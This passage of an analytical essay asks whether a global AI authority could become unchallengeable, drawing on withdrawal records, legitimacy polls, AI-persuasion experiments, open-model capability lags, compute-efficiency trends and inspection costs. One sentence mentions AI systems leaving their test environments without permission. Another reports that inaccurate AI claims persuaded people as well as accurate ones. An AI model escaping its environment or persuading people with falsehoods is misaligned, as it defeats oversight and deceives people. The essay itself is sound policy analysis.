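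Automation would also make the members more dependent on the authority. If it ran the most advanced AI and shared the results, members' hospitals, power grids and armies might come to rely on them. A government that left would have to manage without that AI or build a replacement while the authority tried to stop it. Existing organizations show a mild version of this effect. Withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner, and one member's damaging exit can discourage others from leaving. With advanced AI at stake, leaving could do a state so much harm that the right to leave would mean little, long before the authority had factories of its own.

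### Would states hand over what remains?

States have reasons to give an authority its own chips, energy and force. Two rivals might each rather put a dangerous technology under neutral control than let the other have it. A government without a chip industry would lose little by supporting the transfer, since it has no leverage over the chip supply. An authority that earned money from AI could also pay for the factories and share the profits. And, as with automation, the transfer might happen in steps too small to provoke a fight.

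Governments also have a strong reason to refuse. Gray describes the basic problem of delegation, in which states gain efficiency and legitimacy from an independent body but lose some control over it. They can normally cut its funding or leave, but neither would have much effect on a body with its own chips and armed force.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that countries are more likely to withdraw when their power is declining, because their bargaining position will be weaker later. If the authority were about to acquire its own chip factories, the states that supplied its chips would all soon lose bargaining power. They would have a reason to threaten to leave while the threat still worked, and to demand a veto or a role in running the factories in exchange for staying. This motive would be strongest just before the authority acquired the factories, provided the states saw it coming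 and did not expect a rival to cooperate without them.

The likely compromise is an authority in which a few states keep special rights, as the permanent members of the Security Council do. Those states could still bring it down, so its power would not be strictly unchallengeable, but for other states the difference might be slight. Chesterman notes that in 2024 the UN found only seven states, all members of the G7 group of wealthy countries, that were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives. A hundred states were party to none. If the Dutch or US government could cut off the authority's chips but did not want to, that ability would do little to protect a country in the last group.

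## Loss of public support and AI persuasion: surveys and experiments

If Dutch or American voters turned against an AI authority, their government might want to cut off the authority's chips. Most British members of Parliament wanted to stay in the European Union, but voters chose to leave in a 2016 referendum, and Britain left in January 2020. Skeptics expect a global AI authority to face similar pressure, because it would impose rules on billions of people who never elected its leaders. It could lose legitimacy, the belief among citizens or governments that it has the right to rule.

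### Whose support matters

Citizens can rarely act on an international body directly, so their opinions matter mainly through the governments they elect. Public hostility has made it harder for World Trade Organization members to agree on new trade rules, and it has often made it harder for governments to carry out the reforms that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribes.

Governments care more about their own supporters than about the average citizen. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2026 in which 54% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the UN. A few months earlier, President Trump had announced that the United States would leave dozens of UN bodies. Ideological division helps to explain the difference, since 76% of liberals liked the UN but only 35% of conservatives did. An AI authority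 could likewise keep majority support in a country and still lose the support of its government.

The authority's own staff also have to believe in it, at least until AI does their work. The Romanian army, for example, brought Ceaușescu down when it stopped treating his orders as legitimate.

Low public trust does not always do an institution much damage. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) reports that average trust in the EU fell from about 60% in 2007 to about 38% in 2013, after the financial crisis, and recovered to about 45% in 2017. While trust was low, member governments gave the EU new powers to supervise large banks. In Britain, trust stayed between 20% and 40% from 2003 to 2017, the lowest of the six countries in the study, but Britain left only after its government held a referendum. Distrust had its greatest effect where voters could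 act on it directly, and few countries would be likely to hold a referendum on membership of an AI authority.

### Whether support is declining

Dellmuth and Tallberg found no consistent long-term decline in public support for international organizations. They used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which have asked people in many countries how much confidence they have in the UN. The share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" fell from about 58% in 1994 to 46% in 2014, then recovered slightly to 48%. Confidence in national governments was lower throughout. In the United States, confidence in the UN fell from about 55% in 1999 to 35% in 2009, then rose to about 45%. In Japan it stayed near 60%. Support for the South American trade bloc Mercosur grew from just under half of citizens in 2001 to about two thirds in 2015.

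The list of countries surveyed changes from one round to the next, which may explain part of the fall in the UN's average.

Polls from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether public support is rising or falling. The Pew Research Center interviewed 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May. In the median country, 55% had a favourable opinion of the UN and 37% an unfavourable one. Since Pew last asked, in 2024 or 2025, favourable opinions had fallen in ten countries and risen only in Sri Lanka. In Nigeria they fell from 80% to 63% in a single year. Pew's median for 2025 was 61%, but it covered a different set of 25 countries, so the two medians do not show a fall of six points.

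By contrast, a poll for the Rockefeller Foundation found rising trust in the UN and the World Health Organization. It surveyed 35,339 people in July and August, with quotas in each country, according to Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026). Trust in the UN rose from 58% in 2025 to 62%, and trust in the World Health Organization rose from about 60% to 69%, according to The Straits Times' *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions*. Trust in other bodies can be much lower, such as the 44% the Rockefeller Foundation reported for the IMF in 2025.

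*Global Poll* (Jaura, 2026) reports a smaller survey for the United Nations Foundation, with 5,000 respondents in 20 countries. In the Global South, 65% of people trusted the UN and other international institutions to make progress on the problems that mattered most to them, compared with 44% in the Global North. Only 13% of all respondents called the UN outdated and unnecessary, while 52% thought it was necessary but struggling to deliver results. People may therefore keep supporting an institution they think works badly.

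Some of this disagreement probably arises because pollsters ask about different things ("confidence", "trust" or a "favourable opinion") and recruit people in different ways. In Japan, where confidence in the UN was about 60% for decades, Pew found in 2026 that only 36% had a favourable opinion of it. Either Japanese opinion fell sharply within a few years or the two questions measure different attitudes.

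Age differences are another reason not to assume that support will decline. Pew found that adults under 35 viewed the UN more favorably than those over 50 in 21 of the 37 countries. Support would grow if young people kept their views as they got older, though they may become more critical.

These ratings, like the record of withdrawals, concern organizations much weaker than an AI authority might be. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Conclusion*, describe an experiment in which Americans and Germans judged the legitimacy of imaginary international organizations with different features. An organization's authority and purpose affected their judgements, but its procedures and performance mattered more. Americans rated organizations meant to fight climate change or promote free trade as less legitimate than ones meant to keep peace and security. An AI authority would probably present itself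 as a security body, which might help it at first.

### How much messages from political leaders change

The skeptic might reply that support for a body can collapse quickly once prominent people attack it. Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how easily praise and criticism change opinions of international organizations. In January 2015 they surveyed 9,673 people in Germany, Britain and the United States about the UN, the IMF, the World Trade Organization, the EU and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Some participants first read a short statement praising or criticizing the organization's democratic procedures or its success at solving problems. The statement came from national governments, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) or the organization itself. A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10.

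On average, praise raised confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from NGOs added 0.36 points. An organization's praise of itself had no statistically significant effect, but confidence fell when it admitted failings.

Dellmuth and Tallberg's weakest result is their conclusion that criticism works better than praise, which would help opponents of an AI authority. The two average effects differ by only 0.04 points on an 11-point scale. The significance test compares people who read criticism with people who read praise, and those groups would differ even if both kinds of message had equally strong effects. For governments and NGOs, praise had the larger effect. The advantage of criticism seems to come mostly from organizations' messages about themselves.

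A quarter of a point is a small change, but a single short statement produced it. The participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how long the change lasted or what effect years of repetition would have.

In other experiments, Dellmuth and Tallberg told people in Germany and the United States where political parties stood on issues involving NATO and the UN. The messages mainly changed the views of American Democrats. They also found that opinions of the EU and NAFTA, which politicians had argued about for years, were harder to shift than opinions of the IMF, the UN and the World Trade Organization. A new AI authority would start out unfamiliar, so a few prominent critics could do it a lot of harm in its early years. Decades later, many people would have settled views about it that both critics and supporters would find hard to change.

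If self-praise fails as it did in 2015, the authority could not expect to defend itself with press releases. AI systems that talk to people individually might work better.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Kobi Hackenburg and his collaborators have run the largest direct comparisons between AI and skilled human persuaders. Their 2025 study in *Science* found that giving people information was the most effective strategy for AI, and that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it changed someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI using that strategy with expert human persuaders. The paper, posted in June 2026 and later extended with a follow-up survey, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

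In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for that position, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

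The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. Others had qualified through a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, and 19 were professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

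| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they changed opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. No individual human did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

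The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only matched the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. An authority could therefore win people over with false statements about its record, at least until somebody they trusted showed the statements were false.

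The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. An authority that relied on AI persuasion would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add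 up or people grow tired of them.

### What the experiments leave out

The participants had agreed to take part and were earning about £12 an hour. Outside a study, people who distrust an authority may close the chat window, and it is hard to get anyone to spend 14 minutes reading about a regulator. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that differences in who sees a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. Their participants also did not know who had set the AI's goal. Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but a label naming the authority could have a stronger effect, since people in the 2015 experiment discounted organizations that praised themselves.

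Each conversation was about a single policy, but a person's view of an institution also depends on their experience with it. An AI might convince someone that an inspection regime is reasonable, and then the inspectors might close the factory where that person works.

A change in attitude does not always produce action, either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. Conversations full of facts, which change attitudes best, were less effective at getting people to act politically. An authority might therefore improve its poll ratings with such conversations without making people willing to vote for its defenders.

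The most important limitation of the experiments for this question is that no participant heard one AI argue for a policy and an equally good AI argue against it. In the human-run stage, governments, companies and opposition parties would all have such systems, and there is no reason to think the authority would win that contest. But an authority that licensed AI could prevent a fair contest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds and controls the systems could decide which positions they will argue for. An authority might license only models that refuse to campaign against it, and justify the rule as protection against manipulation. People would then hear no opposing AI, as in the experiments, except where they could still run a model that the authority did not control.

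### Opposition that nobody can see

A ruler can also settle for controlling what people say, but that leaves a danger from opposition that surveys cannot detect. People who dislike a regime hide their views if speaking out is dangerous, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. How dangerous it is depends on how many others are already speaking out. Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

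Suppose a population consists of ten equal groups. One always protests and one never does. Each of the other eight joins once a certain share of the population is protesting, and their thresholds are 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. With 10% protesting, nobody else joins and the regime looks secure. If a price rise or a scandal lowers the threshold of one of the two groups at 20% to 10%, that group joins and the share reaches 20%. The other group with a 20% threshold then joins, which brings in the next, and so on until 90% are protesting, although only one group's threshold changed, and only slightly.

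On 21 December 1989, Ceaușescu spoke to a large crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to show support. People in the crowd began to boo him on live television, and he was executed four days later.

High approval in a poll would therefore reveal little about real support for an AI authority that punished its critics. Kuran's model explains why a collapse can come without warning, but it supports the skeptic less than it may seem to. It also implies that widespread hatred can stay hidden indefinitely if people's thresholds for joining a protest never allow one to spread. Protesters against a worldwide body would also have to act in many countries at once, or persuade their own governments to break with it.

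### What a censor cannot find out

Fear also creates a problem for the ruler, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more a dictator relies on repression, the less reason anyone has to tell him the truth, so he cannot know how much support he has. He may buy the loyalty of people who were already loyal and overlook the ones about to turn on him.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2022 that AI could make this problem worse, even if it is used to read everything people write and predict what they think. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and censorship has already distorted the data in a closed society. Democracies have elections, courts and a critical press to reveal their mistakes, although AI can damage those as well. An autocrat who lacks them may receive confident predictions that repeat his own assumptions,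 and act on them.

A good reply is that AI could learn from what people do as well as what they say, and behaviour such as emigration, absence from work or secret purchases is harder to fake than a survey answer. It could also compare millions of private conversations. But once some people are punished for a pattern of behaviour, others learn to avoid it, and the system loses that signal. No experiment has shown which effect would be stronger, and much better AI could change the answer.

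But an authority would not need to know everyone's opinions to survive. In the example with ten groups, it would only have to find the group whose threshold had fallen and buy it off, or arrest its organizers before the next group noticed. Surveillance that is poor at measuring average opinion may still be good at this. AI would then make revolt less likely while doing little to correct the authority's mistakes. If laboratories lose their licences for reporting accidents, for example, they will stop reporting them, and an AI trained on their reports will overestimate how well the rules work. The authority could then remain in power while badly misjudging the danger it was founded to prevent.

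### An authority that does not need support

These arguments apply while the authority needs something from the people it rules. In the automated stage, unpopularity could still deprive it of chips or money, and voters could stop their governments from handing over more power. In the dominant stage, it would need nothing from them, and even the largest protests could not turn its machines against it.

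MacAskill goes further in his Forethought essay, arguing that after AGI a dictatorship's population would be much more likely to endorse the regime than to secretly hate it, because somebody would have designed them to. Most new beings would probably be AI systems with chosen preferences, and parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children as well. People might also alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Rulers who were certain that no one would rebel would not need to spy on anyone.

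This depends on technology that does not exist, and on the designers getting the preferences right. It would also not apply to the people alive when the authority became dominant, because nobody had designed them. They might detest the authority and say so openly. If its AI systems stayed loyal, it could publish the polls and let the protests continue without changing its policies.

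## Spread of AI capability beyond the authority's control: measurements

An authority that could ignore public opinion would still have to fear opponents with AI as good as its own. Skeptics expect such opponents to appear, because software costs almost nothing to copy and other developers have so far matched most advances in AI within months. But they did so while anyone was free to publish a model, and an authority could change that.

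### How capability spreads

Researchers spread AI capability openly by publishing their methods. In 2017 a team at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a public paper. Developers of open-weight models also release the trained models themselves, so users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the release of models with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

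A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much computation to train, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, because someone must first train the stronger model.

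Theft and smuggling are harder to measure. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the model's parameters online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. US prosecutors have also brought several cases over smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China. These cases show that leaks happen despite company security and export controls, but they are a poor guide to how common leaks are because they include only the ones that were discovered.

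The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling, so a group may eventually be able to train its own instead of stealing one. AI systems that leave their test environments without permission could also spread capability, even if no person intended it.

### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. To measure the lag on each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. They compared models using an index of general capability that combines scores on many tests. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October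 2025.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. The researchers recalculated the index on many random resamples of the scores and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

AISI tested AI models' skill at cyberattacks with 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

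Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its work on the subject, has newer results. In October 2026 the leading open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
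| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the general gap grew slightly, and the two organizations used different tests.

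Most of the known errors make open models look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

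An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the sharp improvement that the leading models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two institutes later tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. The headline gives distillation as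 a possible reason. If that is right, copying a better model's answers may transfer its ordinary skills more easily than its most advanced ones.

Still, the skeptic can point out that open developers have stayed this close with far fewer resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

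### How quickly computing needs fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same capability. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the training method and data. The estimate of *k*, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in each family share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing this yearly rise by *k* and taking the exponential gives about a 6-fold reduction a year. The estimate is fragile, because results for different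 Llama families ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year.

Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that agree on roughly 3 to 4 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times, but forecasts about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's essay on the subject gives a guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

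Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. The resulting catch-up rate includes developers who learned from existing models, so it is probably closer to what an authority should worry about than the rate at which the leaders improve. But one commenter on the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high. A few unusual models can distort this kind of analysis. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly although GPT-5 took about a fifth of the computation. If we treated that difference as a monthly trend, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 240 million a year.

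Small developers may also benefit less than large ones from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs in small experiments. For very small training runs, of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with a common estimate of 22,000 for the whole field. Most of the gain came from two changes that help more as runs grow larger. The experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than modern training runs and didn't measure improvements in data, so they can't establish how much a small group would gain today.

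### When a small group could train a dangerous model

Suppose a dangerous capability currently requires a training run of 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. A small group can run only 10²³, about what Alibaba used for Qwen-7B, a small model from 2023. The group has to wait until the requirement falls by a factor of 1,000, which takes ln 1,000 / ln *g* years if the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year.

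Chips also get cheaper: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Someone with a fixed budget gains from both trends, so the last column shows *g* multiplied by 1.3.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years to a 1,000-fold fall | Years with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 7.2 |
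| 3 times | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.7 |

An authority could respond by requiring licenses for smaller training runs, but each tightening would gain little time. Lowering the threshold tenfold gains about two years if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and about 15 months if it falls sixfold. The authority would also have to monitor a growing amount of computing power, at growing expense.

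The table assumes that the trend continues, that the group learns about every improvement, and that it has to train the model itself. If someone releases or steals the parameters, the group only has to run the model, which is much cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI from no more than a year earlier.

The skeptic might compare the spread of AI with that of nuclear weapons. The basic physics of the bomb is public, yet only nine countries have one, partly because it is hard to make the uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, and a few countries control them. But a bomb still needs kilograms of nuclear material, while the computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling severalfold each year.

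### What an authority could change

Nobody has measured how AI spreads when a government is trying to stop it everywhere. Open models trail the best closed models by only a few months, partly because Z.ai, Moonshot and others choose to release them, can legally do so, and can learn from competitors' published research and publicly available systems. An authority could ban releases, restrict research papers and stop the public from using its best models, which could increase the lag from months to years. American policy in 2026 was far less strict. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

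The efficiency estimates have the same limitation. They come from an industry in which thousands of researchers share ideas and change employers. If an authority kept its discoveries secret, outsiders would have to rediscover them, probably with worse equipment, but they would still have all the published methods and released models. An authority founded in 2027 could ban new open models but could not recall GLM-5.3. The later states create an authority, the more capability people outside it will already have.

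Removing competition could also slow the authority's AI development. Rivalry gives companies a reason to build better models quickly, while a monopoly might prefer to move slowly, as many advocates of an authority want. Outsiders would then find it easier to catch up.

### Whether a leaked system could compete

The main reply to the skeptic is that a leaked system threatens the authority only if it can compete with the systems the authority has by then. A thief who copies the authority's best model can run only as many copies as his chips allow. With a hundredth of the authority's computing power, he would have about a hundredth of its AI workforce, and the authority may soon train a better model.

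*AGI and Lock-in* relies on this advantage in numbers to argue that a dominant institution would need to stop only the leaks that let outsiders build weapons of mass destruction or an organization of comparable strength.

Meanwhile, the capability a challenger needs keeps rising. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, while better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year to a model trained with a fixed amount of computation. A group whose computing power never grew would therefore fall another 0.75 points behind the best models in three years, even if it learned every new method immediately. For comparison, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 points.

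In the worked example, if the computation needed to train a model as good as today's best fell by a factor of 3 each year, the small group could train one after 6.3 years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 5 each year. If that continued, the largest runs would by then use about 25,000 times as much computation as today's. Growth will probably slow well before that, but the group could still fall far behind without losing access to anything it has now.

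A lead of a few months could also come to matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A challenger that copied the authority's AI would have to act before the copy became obsolete.

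This reply depends on the authority continuing to improve. If it stopped only its own technological progress to keep its policies fixed, it would lose its lead. Outsiders gaining 0.3 points a year would close a one-point gap in just over three years. The authority would have to stop nearly everyone else's research as well, which is much harder than staying ahead.

The reply is also weaker before the dominant stage. A small group may never match the authority, but a large country with its own chips could. If its government stole the authority's best model, it could run many copies, connect them to its army and factories, and start improving them. In the human-run stage, the authority might not have better AI than its members, and its power would consist mostly of licences and inspections. The spread of capability to powerful states would seriously threaten it at that stage, even if spread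 to criminals or hobbyists did not.

### Destruction without parity

Some uses of AI do not require a system as good as the authority's. A model that can help design a dangerous virus doesn't become less dangerous when the authority builds a better one. For such uses the absolute level of capability matters, and the waiting times in the table are more worrying because a small group needs to reach the required level only once.

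Open models months behind the leading ones are already good enough for some cyberattacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that one such model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Better AI can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An authority with much better AI could quickly find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, but the hospitals and power companies under its rule might still be slow to install the fixes.

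A group that can cause a disaster may still be unable to replace the authority. Terrorists who released a virus, for example, might kill millions and leave the authority in charge of the survivors. An authority in the dominant stage would be especially hard to remove this way, since a pandemic would not kill its AI systems. It would be more vulnerable to a cyberattack that reached those systems.

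A credible threat might achieve more than an attack. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A state or group that could threaten comparable harm might force the authority to leave it alone or change a policy. The authority's power would then be open to challenge, even though nobody could match its AI. The threat would work only if the authority cared about what the attacker could destroy and couldn't disarm the attacker first. A humane authority would therefore be easier to pressure than one indifferent to human deaths.

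The same danger gives governments a reason to strengthen the authority. If a small group with an old model could cause a catastrophe, states might agree to closer surveillance and faster intervention than they would accept to stop a commercial rival. They might agree to much more after an attack, which would fit Chesterman's argument that crises produce major institutions. The spread of AI could weaken the authority's monopoly and also persuade its members to give it powers that are harder to take back.

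## The cost of monitoring the whole world: estimates

Governments frightened by the spread of dangerous AI might agree to closer surveillance, but skeptics can doubt that an authority would have the money and equipment to monitor the whole world. Whether they are right depends on what the authority has to watch. Inspecting large data centres would be cheap compared with other government spending. Small computers and AI research would be harder to monitor, mostly because they are easy to hide. Watching every person on Earth with an AI as capable as a human would have cost several times the world's annual output at 2022 prices.

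### Large data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that describes such inspections in detail. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs above 10²². Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI processor) would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements could show what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

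The draft sets target dates for finding every group of chips above a given size.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time needed for a banned training run | Target date | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use |
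| 1 | 32 years | Never | No use |

No government has tried to monitor the whole world, so the dates are only plans. The largest sites are easy to find because of their electricity use. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen would be harder to find this way, because they draw about 11 kilowatts, which a house with electric heating might use on a cold day.

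Existing inspectorates do comparable work for modest sums. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, so it spends about €245,000 a year on each. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 inspections of chemical industry sites, according to OPCW (2025). The organization that prepares for a complete ban on nuclear tests relies mainly on a worldwide network of 337 planned stations and laboratories to detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. AI training produces no such signals, so an AI authority would have to inspect sites in person.

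A more intensive inspection system would still be affordable. To keep two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 1,000 data centres, the authority would need about ten people per site, or 10,000 in all. At €150,000 each, they would cost €1.5 billion a year, about nine times what the IAEA spends on verification. The chips for a single data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

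Governments are reluctant to pay even for the existing inspectorates. The IAEA's member states froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, although the agency was overseeing a record amount of nuclear material. The OPCW had planned 241 industry inspections a year but cut the number to 210 for 2026. India objected in *Agenda 10(e)* that the same budget could pay for 241. Thirty-two states were behind on their payments to the OPCW. In its comments on the IAEA's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's contributions, was still unpaid. The MIRI draft would charge only the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could cripple the inspectorate by not paying.

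Money also cannot buy access to sites. The IAEA knew where Iran's declared nuclear sites were, but it stopped all field verification there in February 2026 (IAEA 2026). Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

### Small computers and research

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because smaller groups of chips would be even harder to find. But they assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of control, the authority would have to lower its limit at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. By then it would have to find single chips, which, according to the table, it could never do. Smuggling adds to the problem, since Scher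 and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 groups of 16.

If training kept getting more efficient, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, so the authority would have to monitor research too.

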